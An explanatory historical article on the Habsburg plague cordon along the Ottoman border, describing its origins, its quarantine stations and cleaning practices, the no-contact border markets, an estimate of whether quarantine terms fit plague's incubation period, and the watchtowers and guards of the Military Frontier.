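# The Habsburg plague cordon on the Ottoman border, and what it shows about permanent quarantine

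## What was the plague cordon, and why was it made permanent?

The Habsburg plague cordon (German: *Pestkordon*) was a permanent line of guard posts and quarantine stations on the land border between the Habsburg Monarchy and the Ottoman Empire. The Habsburg dynasty ruled its central European lands from Vienna, and the Ottoman sultans ruled most of the Balkans from Istanbul. The cordon ran for 1,800 to 1,900 kilometres, from the Adriatic to the Carpathian Mountains, and lasted from the 1720s to the 1850s, with one collapse during the war of 1737 to 1739. It was meant to keep plague out while still letting people and goods cross. Anyone coming from the Ottoman side had to enter through a quarantine station, where staff held and inspected travellers, animals and goods, and cleaned whatever they thought might carry disease. Until a reform in 1785, they did this even when there were no reports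 of plague near the border.

On 15 September 1753, for example, a girl named Ruscha left the Ottoman town of Grocka and crossed the Danube to the Habsburg town of Pančevo, about thirty kilometres upstream. The quarantine station there released her on 12 October. Pešalj (2019), in *Monitoring migrations*, found her in the station's tables and inferred the rest of her stay from normal practice at the time. Although officials knew that her home district was free of disease, a trip of several hours took her four weeks.

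### The disease

Plague is an infection with the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, which lives mostly in small mammals and their fleas. *Disease information about plague*, a factsheet from the European Union's disease-control agency (ECDC), names wild rodents as the natural reservoir, the population in which an infection persists and from which it can spread again. Many of these rodents carry the bacterium without falling visibly ill. But black rats, which live close to people and catch the infection from wild rodents, usually die of it quickly, and their fleas then look for new hosts.

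People catch bubonic plague, the most common form, from flea bites. It makes the lymph nodes swell into painful lumps (buboes), and the first symptoms appear two to six days after infection. Pneumonic plague infects the lungs. It can develop from bubonic plague or be caught by breathing in droplets from someone who has the pneumonic form, and symptoms follow within one to three days. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Plague* (2026) gives an incubation period of one to seven days for plague in general. It puts the death rate from untreated bubonic plague at 30 to 60 percent, while ECDC puts it at 40 to 70 percent. Untreated pneumonic plague kills almost everyone who catches it. The untreated rates apply to the eighteenth century because there were no antibiotics.

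The two forms pose different problems for a border guard. Someone with pneumonic plague is very infectious but often dies within a day of falling ill, so he will not get far on foot. Someone incubating bubonic plague can walk for days and look healthy, but ECDC notes that this form rarely passes directly between people unless human fleas are very numerous. A healthy-looking traveller with infected fleas in his clothes may have been a worse risk than a visibly sick one, and a bale of cloth or a rat could bring the infection without a sick person.

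Nobody running the cordon knew any of this, because bacteriologists didn't identify the plague bacterium until 1894. Most physicians blamed miasma, a poisonous vapour that they believed could cling to people, animals and goods. Pešalj quotes a Habsburg official, Friedrich Wilhelm von Taube, who claimed in 1777 that the tassel on an officer's sabre had started an epidemic because everyone who touched it fell sick. The general worry about textiles was still quite sensible, because cloth can carry infected fleas.

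### Quarantine and cordons

Quarantine means holding people, animals or goods that may carry an infection, before anyone knows whether they do. If the holding period is longer than the incubation period, an infected person will fall ill inside the station, and anyone who stays well can leave. In 1377 the port city of Dubrovnik began isolating ships from infected places for thirty days. The period later grew to forty, which gave the practice its name (from the Italian *quaranta*). Tognotti (2013), in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, concludes that nobody knows why forty was chosen, but lists Hippocratic medicine, Pythagorean number theory and the forty days of Jesus in the desert as possible reasons. Venice opened the first permanent plague hospital, on an island, in 1423.

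The Habsburg stations had three alert levels, healthy, suspicious and plague, which in the mid-eighteenth century usually meant quarantines of twenty-one, twenty-eight and forty-two days. Even the shortest was three times the longest incubation period WHO gives for plague. Some of the extra time was useful, because goods don't show symptoms, and Tognotti argues that forty days also gave infected fleas time to die.

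The officials had arrived at this by experience, with surprisingly little help from theory. According to a 1739 instruction for Habsburg staff in plague-stricken Belgrade, proper cleaning destroyed the poison completely, and the waiting period afterwards only served to calm ordinary people, who shrank from anyone who had not gone through it. Judging by modern biology, the waiting was much more useful than the instruction claimed.

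A port is a convenient place for quarantine because an arriving ship is already isolated and has to come in through the harbour. On land a traveller can walk around the station, so a guarded line, called a sanitary cordon, closes the ground between the official crossings and forces traffic into them. Balázs and Foley (2010), in *The Austrian success of controlling plague in the 18th century*, describe the Habsburg system as a combination of the two, with stations of the seaport type on the main trade routes and a traditional cordon joining them.

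### The border and the Military Frontier

A cordon also needs a definite border, and for most of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries there was none. Ingrao and Pešalj's *The Transitional Empire* (2013) describes a broad zone of forts and raids where the two empires' claims overlapped and some peasants paid taxes to both. The peace of Carlowitz in 1699 replaced this zone with a boundary in the modern sense. Between 1699 and 1701 a joint commission travelled the whole border, marked it with heaps of earth and wooden poles, and recorded where the markers stood. Few European borders of the time were defined so exactly. After later wars shifted it, the border mostly followed natural barriers: the rivers Una, Sava and Danube, and then the Carpathians. From 1739 not even fishermen were allowed to cross the middle of the river.

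The Military Frontier, a strip of Habsburg land under army rule, lay behind the line. It grew out of sixteenth-century defences against Ottoman raids. Its farmers held their land in return for military service, and many of them were Orthodox Christians who had left Ottoman territory for the promise of land, light taxes and freedom of worship. According to Ingrao and Pešalj, these border soldiers (German: *Grenzer*) eventually made up about a quarter of the Habsburg army, at a fraction of what regular regiments cost. In the eighteenth century the strip was about 1,900 kilometres long and 15 to 50 kilometres deep, according to *Austrian Measures for Prevention and Control of the Plague Epidemic* (Bronza, 2019). Its area was 47,400 square kilometres, somewhat more than present-day Denmark.

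When Vienna wanted permanent guards against plague, a large armed population that already owed it service was living along much of the border. But in the Banat (the plain north of the Danube, opposite Serbia) and in Transylvania, local peasants guarded the border at first, and did it less well. The army extended the Military Frontier to both provinces only in the 1760s, and from then on the cordon ran along the Frontier's outer edge.

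### How often was there plague on the other side?

Judging by the surviving records, plague was very often present in the Ottoman Empire. Bronza reports that in the eighteenth century it was present in Istanbul in 64 years, in Wallachia and Moldavia (Ottoman dependencies in what is now Romania and Moldova) in 45, in Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina in 41, in Bulgaria in 18 and in Mesopotamia in 4.

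The provinces directly across the border mattered most for the cordon. If plague was in Wallachia and Moldavia in 45 years of the century and in Serbia and Bosnia in 41, then at least one neighbour had it in between 45 and 86 years, depending on how far the two sets of years overlap. A Habsburg official could expect plague somewhere along the border about every second year, and possibly much more often. The Vienna sanitary authorities wrote in 1761 that plague was "almost always present" in Turkey. In modern terms, they regarded it as endemic there, meaning that it persisted without being brought in from outside.

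The counts do not quite establish that. A plague year is any year in which somebody recorded plague, whether ten people died or ten thousand. The counts also do not show whether the infection had survived locally in rodents or had just arrived with a caravan. Gaps between plague years are hard to interpret too, because, as the Institut Pasteur points out, plague can seem to vanish for years and then return. India had an outbreak in 1994 after almost thirty years in which people believed the disease was gone.

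Some of the differences between regions also look like differences in record-keeping. Bulgaria lies on the main road from Istanbul to Serbia, yet it has fewer than half as many plague years as either. Plague may sometimes have gone around it, by sea or through Wallachia, but it seems at least as likely that fewer people there wrote reports that historians can now find. If so, Bulgaria's 18 is an undercount, and the figures for the border provinces, which Habsburg officials watched closely, are probably more accurate.

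Another reason not to treat these numbers as peculiarly Ottoman is that much of Christian Europe once had plague about as often as the sultan's Balkan provinces did in 1750. Pešalj cites the historian Daniel Panzac for a range of 41 to 64 plague years per century in Ottoman Europe, against 29 to 61 for western and eastern Europe between 1347 and 1650. By 1750 the disease had become rare farther west, so the Habsburg border separated a region that had plague from one that mostly did not.

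### Why a permanent cordon?

Land cordons were normally temporary. When plague broke out in Marseille in 1720, authorities in France and neighbouring countries let people through only if they had health certificates and had to travel, and they lifted the controls after the epidemic ended. Governments that set up such cordons treated traffic itself as the danger and tried to minimise it for a while. They accepted the damage to trade because they expected it to be short.

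The Habsburgs first tried temporary cordons. Plague entered Hungary in 1709, towards the end of a long rebellion there, and in 1710 Emperor Joseph I ordered a cordon between Hungary and the Austrian provinces to the west. Plague still reached those provinces and Bohemia, and by 1712 it had reached Vienna. A similar effort in 1719 protected Austria and Bohemia, but not Hungary or the lands in northern Serbia and Lesser Wallachia (the western part of Wallachia) that the Habsburgs had just conquered. Through the early 1720s the government kept putting up cordons when plague approached and taking them down when it receded. Because plague was present across the border in at least 45 years out of a hundred, this policy amounted to an intermittent blockade of Ottoman trade.

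By then Vienna wanted that trade badly. At Carlowitz in 1699 its negotiators had obtained a general promise of free commerce but not the tax privileges that French, English and Dutch merchants enjoyed in Ottoman markets. In 1717 the court declared Trieste and Rijeka, its harbours on the Adriatic, free ports. A year later, after another victorious war, it obtained a commercial treaty at Passarowitz. Merchants of each empire could now visit all markets in the other and pay a single customs duty of three percent. The court expected to buy raw materials, sell finished goods and run large surpluses. (Trade did grow through the century. The surpluses never came; the Monarchy bought more than it sold throughout.)

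Pešalj's central argument is that the permanent cordon's official goal was to protect free travel and trade from epidemics, which was almost the opposite of a cordon's usual purpose. Merchants could plan for a known three-week delay at the border, but not for a route that might close at any rumour of plague from Bosnia. Nor could a government that hoped to fund itself from their customs payments. Jesner (2022), in *Cordon Militaire*, also links the cordon to trade, arguing that growing commerce brought the threat of plague, which helped turn a military line into a sanitary one.

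The timing of the cordon is some evidence for a commercial motive. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, the Habsburg commissioner who helped mark out the new border after 1699, proposed a permanent sanitary cordon at that point, but the court turned him down. No one acted on the idea for another quarter of a century, and the treaty of 1718 was signed in the meantime. But the epidemic that reached Vienna also occurred in those years, and fear of a repeat would also explain the change of mind. Pešalj treats the two motives as tightly interwoven. Trade better explains why the cordon allowed crossings, since a government that was only afraid of plague could have closed the border and left it closed.

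The Habsburg monarchy could also have copied Venice, which traded with the Ottomans across land borders in Dalmatia, on the eastern Adriatic coast. When there was no plague nearby, Venetian soldiers escorted Ottoman caravans to the ports and back and kept them away from the local people, which was cheaper for everyone than quarantine. The authorities drew a cordon only when plague broke out nearby. Dalmatia had epidemics in 1731, 1733, 1763–64, 1766, 1771 and 1783–84. Venice could tolerate these epidemics because the sea separated the province from the rest of its territory. The Habsburgs had no sea between Transylvania and Vienna, and their escorts would have had to walk much farther. Britain could rely partly on distance, since plague on a ship from the eastern Mediterranean would normally appear long before the ship arrived. Pešalj knows of no comparable permanent system on the Russian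 or Polish borders with the Ottomans.

### From 1726 to the end

The quarantine became permanent when officials stopped abolishing it once an alarm had passed. Quarantine was run from Vienna by the Sanitary Court Commission (from 1753 the Sanitary Court Deputation). In July 1723, after an earlier alarm had passed, the Commission abolished quarantine for persons in Habsburg Serbia. In September 1726 it received news of plague in Istanbul and the Peloponnese and told the army to impose twenty-one days' quarantine on travellers at the land border. In July 1727 it advised cutting the period to fourteen days but not abolishing it. By November the danger was back and the period rose to forty-two days. From then on officials lengthened and shortened the quarantine as the news changed, but for decades they did not drop it. Emperor Charles VI formalised the arrangement in a patent (a published decree)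 on 22 October 1728, and an ordinance of 3 October 1731 fixed the procedures inside the stations.

This first cordon fell apart in the war of 1737 to 1739, in which the Habsburgs also lost northern Serbia and Lesser Wallachia, and the border moved north. In March 1740 the Commission decided to build a new network along the new border, and in July it chose twelve sites. The stations were all working by October 1742. The last two were added in Croatia in 1753, bringing the total to eighteen and covering the whole border from the Adriatic to Poland. On 2 January 1770 the General Sanitary Normative combined the rules into one law for the entire Monarchy. In 1776 Empress Maria Theresa dissolved the Deputation and handed the border stations to the War Council, the highest military authority. The reform of 1785 ended quarantine in healthy times. Ingrao and Pešalj put the effective end of the cordon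 in 1857, one year after the Peace of Paris had freed the Danube from permanent quarantines. The cordon formally existed until the 1870s, when the government abolished it along with the Military Frontier.

### When did it begin?

Historians disagree about when the cordon began, with dates ranging from 1710 to 1770. The Marathon Initiative's *Emperor Joseph's Solution to Coronavirus* (2020) credits Joseph I with creating a continuous cordon on the Ottoman frontier in 1710. Erna Lesky, whose 1957 article is still a standard work, dated it from the patent of October 1728. Bronza follows her but adds that a dense system took shape only after 1763. Balázs and Foley write that the systematic transfer of seaport methods to the land border began in the late 1730s. Gunther Rothenberg, writing in 1973, put the beginning in 1770.

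The 1710 date is the easiest to reject, because Joseph's cordon ran between Hungary and the Austrian provinces, inside the Monarchy, and the government took it down when the danger passed. But the border militia's duty to provide cordon guards began that year and outlasted the cordon.

Pešalj objects that dating the cordon to 1770 mistakes the codification of the law for the start of the practice and ignores about half a century of operation. He is plainly right on the substance, because the Commission's own minutes show quarantine in force on the land border, in principle without a break, from 1726 and 1727. It is less clear whether Rothenberg overlooked the earlier period so completely, since his article has the years 1710 to 1871 in its title. Lesky's date holds up well as the date of the formal decision, but Pešalj objects to relying on it too heavily because some parts of the system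 were older and others came only in the 1730s.

The choice of start date affects how successful the cordon looks. Dating it from 1770 leaves out the collapse of 1737 to 1739, when plague reached Buda and the borders of Lower Austria. If the start date is 1710, the plague that reached Vienna in 1712 counts as a failure of the cordon, even though the Ottoman border had no permanent line yet.

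## How did people and goods pass through a quarantine station?

On 26 February 1752 the quarantine station at Pančevo released five bales belonging to a merchant called Küriack Mihal. Two held spun white cotton, and the others held lining cloth, leather straps and sheepskin leather. Pešalj reproduces part of the station's table for that month, which lists only one person leaving that day, someone other than Mihal. Stations could hold goods longer than people, so he had probably finished his own quarantine already and was waiting for his cotton. The table does not show when he arrived, but the surviving rules and ground plans show how a merchant like him got from the gate to his certificate.

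The quarantine station at Pančevo was fairly quiet. In the four weeks up to 25 March, twenty-seven people, eight horses and 338 bales came in. More than half of the bales arrived on a single day, along with a Greek merchant named Nicola George, his servant and four horses.

### The station and its staff

Each station had an exposed part, for people and goods still in quarantine, and an unexposed part, for goods that had completed quarantine. Staff who handled quarantined goods or had direct contact with travellers also counted as exposed, and the ordinance of 1731 barred them from leaving the station and mixing with the population.

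At Pančevo a palisade ran right around the exposed part. Inside it were fenced quarters for travellers, two large warehouses, stables and an inn that sold food. The surgeon, the overseer of goods and the cleaning servants all lived there. The director and the interpreter lived in the town, which also had the warehouse for cleaned goods and a separate inn for Ottoman merchants who were waiting for their bales or their partners. (Zemun, across the river from Belgrade, kept an exposed interpreter inside the station, ready to go over to the Ottoman side several times a day.)

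The Pančevo station was badly sited. Most stations stood outside towns or on their outskirts, but this one was in the middle of town, with private houses and warehouses on three sides. People in quarantine had to leave the station to fetch fresh water from the River Tamiš, where the townspeople also got theirs. Guards went with them, but officials still thought the risk of mixing was high. Hirsch (2021) reports in *Medicine on the Edge of the Habsburg Territories* that all three quarantines in the Banat were apparently short of water. Vienna and the provincial administration discussed moving the Pančevo station throughout the 1750s and 1760s but never moved it.

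The director ran the station, kept its diary and accounts, and had authority over its guards, who came from the regiments of the Military Frontier. The Monarchy had too few university-educated physicians, so his medical officer was usually a surgeon, which at that time meant a trained craftsman, although Pančevo could afford a physician by 1823. The overseer supervised the handling of goods by the cleaning servants, who also brought firewood to the travellers and looked after the animals. Banovci, which together with Zemun had the most traffic on the border, employed twenty-three people in 1770.

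The director and the surgeon certified at the foot of each monthly table that the staff had cleaned the released goods as instructed and that the surgeon had examined every traveller on entry and exit. From June 1752 a court decree also required the signature of a civil official, who at Pančevo was usually a customs man. The court apparently did not want to rely only on the word of the two men who ran the station.

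### From the gate to the certificate

A merchant first met the surgeon, who looked for signs of disease. If he seemed healthy, the director asked him, under the rules of 1770, for his name, whether he was an Ottoman subject, whether he had Ottoman permission to travel, and whether he carried goods or letters. The questions that mattered most for plague were where he had started, which roads he had taken, how healthy the people along them were, and where he was going. The director turned back anyone who had been in contact with an infected population.

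A merchant had good reason to lie, because an honest answer could mean several more weeks in quarantine or being refused entry. A patent of 1766 set the death penalty for giving a false place of origin to avoid a long quarantine. Many of the merchants used Greek, so in 1753 the Sanitary Court Deputation had the cleaning regulations translated into Greek.

It is hard to tell how thorough the questioning was. Johann Paitsch, the director at Pančevo from 1752 or earlier until 1757, was required to ask people where they came from, but his tables give a place of residence for only about a tenth of them, and most of those were locals from the Habsburg side. He may have asked everyone and seen no need to record the answers in the tables, since he noted health news from across the border in his diary.

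After the questions, the merchant moved into a room with a fireplace and its own yard. He could share it only with people who had entered on the same day. Miasma theory did not require this rule, but it was sensible because it prevented a new arrival from infecting someone who was about to leave. Once a day he went out into the yard so that the surgeon could look him over from a safe distance.

At the end of the term, the director examined the traveller and his belongings again and issued a certificate of good health, which the surgeon also signed. The local military commander then issued a passport for the onward journey. The health boards of European states recognised one another's papers, so the certificate was also useful abroad. Emir Ismael, an Ottoman merchant who had a residence in Vienna in 1767, had entered the Monarchy through Venice without a second quarantine. This saved merchants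 a good deal of time, but it meant the Habsburg lands relied on Venetian surgeons as well as their own.

### How long he stayed

A merchant stayed twenty-one, twenty-eight or forty-two days, depending on which of the three regimes was in force when he arrived. The authorities might also close the station when there was plague in the Ottoman provinces across the border. They set the regime separately for each section of the border, using reports from travellers and informants, so two stations a day's walk apart could have different terms. Buczynski (2021), in *The Plage, Kontumazen and Quarantine*, gives the range as ten to forty-two days, presumably because he includes the shorter terms for people introduced by the reform of 1785.

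By 1769 the physicians had a medical argument for these quarantine periods. They agreed that anyone who had caught plague from miasma would fall ill within twenty-one days, and Gerard van Swieten, the chief medical authority in Vienna, approved this view. By their reasoning, the twenty-one-day quarantine used in healthy times matched the longest possible incubation, and the forty-two-day quarantine used in times of plague was double it.

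The ordinance of 1731 added a rule that if anyone in the station showed symptoms, the staff moved the patient to a hospital and all the other travellers began their quarantine again from the first day. Thirty-five people were in the station at Pančevo on 25 March 1752, when the table ends. If they were on average halfway through a three-week stay, one case would have added about 370 days to their combined stay.

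The restart rule was harsh but made sense if people in the station could infect each other. Bubonic plague rarely passes directly from person to person, as ECDC notes, but fleas spread between travellers who share a room, and infected rats in the building would have endangered everybody. The rule was probably excessive for a man alone behind his own fence. It also gave everyone in the station a reason to hide a fever, though plague is hard to hide for long.

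### What happened to the cotton

The merchant's cotton went to one of the warehouses in the exposed part. The ordinance of 1731 divided goods roughly into four groups by how readily physicians thought miasma would stick to them. Some needed no cleaning, while others were cleaned and spent three to six weeks in the station. Metals, grain and wood counted as harmless, and on the Croatian part of the border live animals and food were exempt from quarantine. Horses left with their owners. The suspicious goods were soft or hairy: raw cotton and wool, cloth, clothes, skins and furs. Customs records from 1741 show that textiles, clothing, footwear and leather made up most of what the Pančevo servants cleaned.

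Servants cleaned goods by washing them, smoking them, or airing them, which meant unpacking the bales and exposing the contents. For stronger treatment, the 1739 instruction for Belgrade recommended boiling vinegar, lye, and the smoke of sulphur, saltpetre, coal and black resin, on the theory that sharp smells and harsh chemicals destroyed the poison. Many of the goods that arrived were not in the ordinance, so each director had to decide how to clean them, and practice varied. In 1750 Ottoman merchants complained that the station at Mehadia washed wool they had already washed and charged them for it, while the stations at Zemun and Pančevo did not. The Sanitary Court Commission told Mehadia to stop.

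The stations also used people to test the goods. Cleaning servants took turns putting their arms deep into bales of linen, cotton and wool, and sleeping on packages of leather and fur. Any miasma in the goods was supposed to stick to the servant and make him ill. In February 1768, three servants who had been sleeping on sheep fleeces at Zemun came down with bubonic plague.

Pešalj compares the servants to guinea pigs, which seems fair. The test was better than the theory behind it, because a hungry flea in a fleece will move to a warm body. Having a man lie on the fleece for several nights was therefore a reasonable way to detect infected fleas, and the result would be known within about a week. Putting an arm in a bale for a short while was a much weaker test, since fleas in the middle of the bale might never reach it. But a servant who fell ill was then a plague patient in a compound full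 of travellers.

The 1768 cases are also about the best evidence that textiles could carry plague. The simplest explanation is that infected fleas arrived alive in the wool, even in midwinter. The servants may instead have caught plague from rats in the warehouse, but the infection would still have had to get into the warehouse somehow, and the goods are the most obvious source.

### Preliminary stations

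In plague years, ordinary stations either closed or refused cotton and wool, but the government wanted both for its textile industry. So from the 1740s it put a preliminary station in front of the main one. Travellers spent a trial period there, and only those who stayed healthy could go on to the main station and begin the regular quarantine.

The first of these were temporary, near Zemun and Brod in 1743. A permanent one was operating at Jupalnic, south of the Mehadia station, by September 1753. In July 1754, merchants who took this route spent fourteen days at Jupalnic and then forty-two at Mehadia, though the government later gave up such long stays. They could bring in cotton even when every other route was shut. In the summer of 1756, after plague appeared in Wallachia, the authorities closed all the stations between Transylvania and the Adriatic for several months, except Jupalnic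 and Mehadia. Pančevo, for example, stayed closed from July 1756 to January 1757.

The arrangement drew trade away from Belgrade, and the Ottoman governor there protested at every closure because he lost his customs income. Vienna offered him a preliminary station of his own, but the people of Belgrade objected to palisades and trenches near their fortress, since these would work equally well as fortifications. Habsburg officials proposed sites farther away and even one on an Ottoman island in the Sava, but this only made the Ottomans more suspicious.

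In 1762 the Slavonian Sanitary Commission (the provincial board responsible for Zemun) turned the existing station at Zemun into the preliminary one and moved the main station to army barracks at Banovci, further inside the Monarchy, with room for 276 people. This required no new building near the border and therefore no Ottoman consent, though the commander of Belgrade formally agreed in April 1763. The main opponent was Datus, the director at Zemun, who feared losing influence and briefly persuaded the provincial commission to back his alternative. The Deputation sent him to Slunj, a station with almost no traffic. By the later 1760s the border had four such pairs of stations, but the general overhaul of the rules in 1770 abolished them.

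The one real advantage of having two stages was that most people who arrived infected would fall ill in the first, where they could delay only other new arrivals and the main station could keep working. But a traveller who was healthy after fourteen days at Jupalnic had already waited twice as long as plague symptoms normally take to appear. Keeping him another six weeks was of little use, though the extra time may have been useful for his wool.

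### Markets without contact

A three-week quarantine made no sense for people who lived near the border and only wanted to exchange salt for grain, so the authorities let them trade at small supervised markets (German: *Rastelle*) where traders from the two sides never touched. Hirsch lists six in the Banat alone, and the Pančevo staff supervised the two at Omoljica and Kovin. In 1768 the Deputation approved such markets for the Karlovac district in Croatia, whose people could not feed themselves without Bosnian grain.

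The market was a long triangle with its open base on the boundary line. Ottoman traders came in through the base. A fence about five feet high kept them from going farther, running along both sides and joining the fencing of the cordon, where soldiers kept watch. A lower barrier cut off the tip of the triangle, and the two parties traded across it while an officer watched from a guardroom. They could trade only foodstuffs and other things that, according to the physicians, miasma did not stick to. The Ottoman buyer paid in goods, or showed his coins and dropped them into warm vinegar. Livestock counted as clean after swimming across a river or through a water-filled ditch.

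By the 1830s the authorities had extended the principle to short trips. A Habsburg subject could cross to the Ottoman side and skip quarantine if he came back the same day and a customs official stayed with him throughout to confirm that he had touched nobody. Pešalj interprets the markets and the later day trips as ways of keeping border residents loyal, since they were best placed to smuggle if the rules became unbearable.

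### Did the terms fit the disease?

WHO gives plague an incubation period of one to seven days. If it was never longer than that, a traveller infected on the day he arrived would have fallen ill within ten days, and the twenty-one-day term was two weeks longer than the longest incubation period.

Ranges like this describe normal cases, and a few people may take longer to develop symptoms. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that incubation periods follow a log-normal curve, which has a long right-hand tail and which epidemiologists commonly use for this purpose. If 95 percent of cases fall within WHO's range and 2.5 percent take longer than seven days, the median is the square root of seven, or about 2.6 days. The share of infected people still without symptoms after *t* days is 1 − Φ((ln *t* − 0.973) / 0.496), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A more pessimistic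 version assumes that 10 percent take longer than seven days, which changes 0.496 to 0.759.

| Days since infection | Still without symptoms, if 2.5% take longer than 7 days | Still without symptoms, if 10% take longer than 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 21 | 0.0015% | 0.3% |
| 42 | about 1 in 80 million | 0.014% |

The shape of the curve is an assumption, so its far end is unreliable, but the figures for twenty-one days are low enough that the details hardly matter. Pešalj counts 1,127 passages through Pančevo in forty-three months, or about 315 a year. Even in the absurd case that every traveller caught plague on the day they arrived, the pessimistic curve would have only about one a year leaving before symptoms appeared. The other curve would have about one every two centuries. For infected travellers, extending quarantine from twenty-one days to forty-two therefore made almost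 no difference. Ten days, the term for people in suspicious times after 1785, looks a little short on the pessimistic curve but adequate on the other.

The spare time still had some value. The surgeon inspected clothed people from a distance and had no laboratory, so he could easily have missed the first day of a fever or a swelling in the groin. After two more weeks, the patient would normally have been obviously ill, dead or recovering.

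Fleas complicate this calculation, because a merchant could arrive uninfected with an infected flea in his coat and not be bitten until later. For his illness to show before release, the bite had to come at least seven days before the end of the term. That meant within the first three days of a ten-day stay, the first fourteen of a twenty-one-day stay, or the first thirty-five of a forty-two-day stay. A short quarantine was therefore safe only if someone dealt with the traveller's clothes when he arrived, whereas a long one left time for the fleas to bite or die.

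Cotton could not show symptoms, so the length of quarantine it needed depended on how long infected fleas could survive inside a bale. That survival time is far less certain than the incubation period, and it varies with temperature and humidity. If Tognotti is right that forty days was enough to kill the fleas, six weeks in a warehouse would have made the cotton safe even if the servants had done nothing to it, while three weeks might not have. The Zemun fleeces suggest that some fleas could survive at least the journey. Estimating the risk as a percentage, as for travellers, would require survival figures for infected fleas in packed wool at Balkan winter temperatures. It seems clear that goods needed a longer quarantine than people, and the rules often required one, though for the wrong reason.

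Several of the cleaning methods were also better than the theory behind them. Boiling liquids and lye kill fleas. Sulphur smoke poisons insects and rats, but only if it reaches them, so it was important to open the bales first. Even the idea that miasma clung to wool and fur but not to iron was a good guide to where fleas hide. The vinegar for the coins was probably useless, since coins don't carry fleas, but it was cheap and did no harm.

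Miasma theory misled the officials about grain. They let it in without cleaning because miasma supposedly did not stick to it, and they made it the main commodity of the no-contact markets. But rats eat grain and travel with it, and a sack from an infected barn could bring in fleas as easily as a fleece could. The risk at the markets was limited because the grain was mostly local and traded in small quantities. Rats may also have been a problem inside the stations. At Pančevo, the officials worried that travellers would mix with townspeople at the river, while only a palisade separated the warehouses of uncleaned goods from the houses next door.

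## How was the rest of the border watched?

The border was about 1,800 kilometres long and had eighteen stations, or one every hundred kilometres. Fields, swamps, forests and mountains lay between them, and the few hundred station officials watched none of this land. Anyone who walked around the palisade could avoid three weeks of quarantine and the cleaning fees. To prevent this, the Monarchy relied on soldiers along the line, harsh penalties, and people near the border informing on one another. It also gathered news of plague from the Ottoman side to know when to post more men.

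### Towers, patrols and boats

Some of the watchtowers were older than the cordon. The army had built them on the Slavonian border with Bosnia soon after 1699 to warn of Ottoman raids, and once the raids stopped, the guards watched for travellers instead. By the mid-1760s there were more than two thousand towers, or one about every 900 metres, according to *Habsburški mejni kordon proti Osmanskemu cesarstvu kot branik zdravja* (Kambič, 2024). Pešalj cites a 1765 order to place towers about fifteen minutes' walk apart on the plains, which roughly fits that spacing. In the wooded hills of Croatia they could stand much closer together.

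The guards in each tower had to be able to see both neighbouring towers and the ground in between. Along the Sava, the towers stood on wooden posts a couple of metres high, so the men could see farther and stay dry when the river rose in spring. A typical tower had one main room and a roofed terrace with a chest-high fence. The men climbed in by a ladder, and in an attack they could pull it up and shoot through holes in the floor.

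A road along the border joined the towers, and patrols went out from them to look for signs of a crossing. They reported to officers in small forts nearby, usually to "most humbly report that there was nothing to report." At night they fired shots to warn neighboring posts of an intruder. By the nineteenth century, guards at the main posts could also raise the alarm by beating a plate hung between two poles with mallets or, after dark, by lighting a bundle of tarred straw on a high pole. An alarm could travel from Dalmatia to Serbia in an hour to an hour and a half, although many alarms were false.

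In the Croatian hills even closely spaced towers left blind spots, so the army added mobile units of 100 to 200 men, called *Seressaner* in German, who hunted robbers, smugglers and deserters. On the Sava and the Danube a battalion of boatmen, founded in 1763–64, patrolled in small galleys with oars, sails and two to four cannons. The boats went out only from spring to autumn, so in winter the watch on the rivers depended on the towers.

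Officials marked only the roads that led to quarantine stations. A patent of 1766 banned the use of all other roads and paths near the border and required officials to hide them. This probably worked well on strangers, who would struggle to find another route, but it could do little to stop people who had grown up there and knew the paths.

### How many men it took

The best figures for the guard come from 1823. Pešalj takes them from Hietzinger's statistical handbook of the Military Frontier, which gives the minimum number of men on the line at each level of danger. The second row of the table shows these numbers divided by 1,800 kilometres. The third row is based on the assumption that a third of the men were on watch at any moment while the others slept, ate or rested.

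| | Healthy times | Plague in distant provinces | Plague at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on the line | 4,179 | 6,798 | 10,066 |
| Guards per kilometre | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Distance between men on watch | 1.3 km | 0.8 km | 0.5 km |
| Men tied up, counting reliefs | 12,537 | 20,394 | 30,198 |

One man can watch 1.3 kilometres of open river bank by day, but not at night or in a forest. Even when plague was at the border and guards stood half a kilometre apart, a careful person who knew where the posts were could have slipped between them.

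The healthy-times figure also comes to only about two men for each of the two thousand towers, too few to keep watch day and night and send out patrols. Many towers may have stood empty in healthy times, or the two thousand may include the extra posts that the army placed between the regular ones when danger rose. The two figures are also about sixty years apart, so the number of towers may have changed.

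The last row is three times the first because the guards changed every week. While one group served, another was returning home and a third was preparing to replace it, so all three groups were unavailable for other duties. The highest level therefore required about 30,000 men, compared with 65,000 to 70,000 soldiers on the whole Frontier in the late 1760s and 1770s.

Tripling is probably a little high as an average. In the Karlovac district in Croatia, men from the farthest villages walked four days to their posts, so a week on the line took them fifteen days, about twice the time they served. Most soldiers presumably lived nearer. But even with doubling, a plague alert kept 20,000 men away from other duties. No government could easily have paid that many men, but the border soldiers served without pay, in exchange for their land.

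### The peasant guards of Transylvania

Transylvania had no Military Frontier until the 1760s. Before then, regular troops guarded the main roads and the stations, and the customs office paid armed peasants, called *plăieși*, to watch the smaller paths over the Carpathians to Wallachia and Moldavia.

In 1752 Dr Grosse, the province's chief plague physician, inspected the guards. He found them badly trained and undisciplined, and he complained that the army, the provincial government and the treasury had never settled who was responsible for what. He concluded that the guards and stations stopped only travellers who didn't know the area, so Transylvania was in practice almost open to locals from either side of the border.

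In 1760 the Sanitary Court Deputation tried to repair the system by ordering accurate lists of the guards, shooting practice and unannounced inspections. No guard was to serve in his home district, and guards were to move on every two weeks, so that they wouldn't be watching their own friends. Nobody enforced these orders properly. A couple of years later the government dissolved the *plăieși* and set up a Military Frontier in Transylvania (1762–66) and another in the Banat (1764–65).

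The border soldiers who replaced the peasants were mostly locals too, so familiarity cannot fully explain why the peasants failed. The soldiers served under officers in a single chain of command, and they held their land on condition of service. Reforms in the older districts in the 1740s and early 1750s had also introduced regular regiments, yearly drills and very harsh discipline. Pešalj concludes that the military made the decisive difference, and that closing the gap in the cordon was at least as important a reason for the extension as gaining more recruits.

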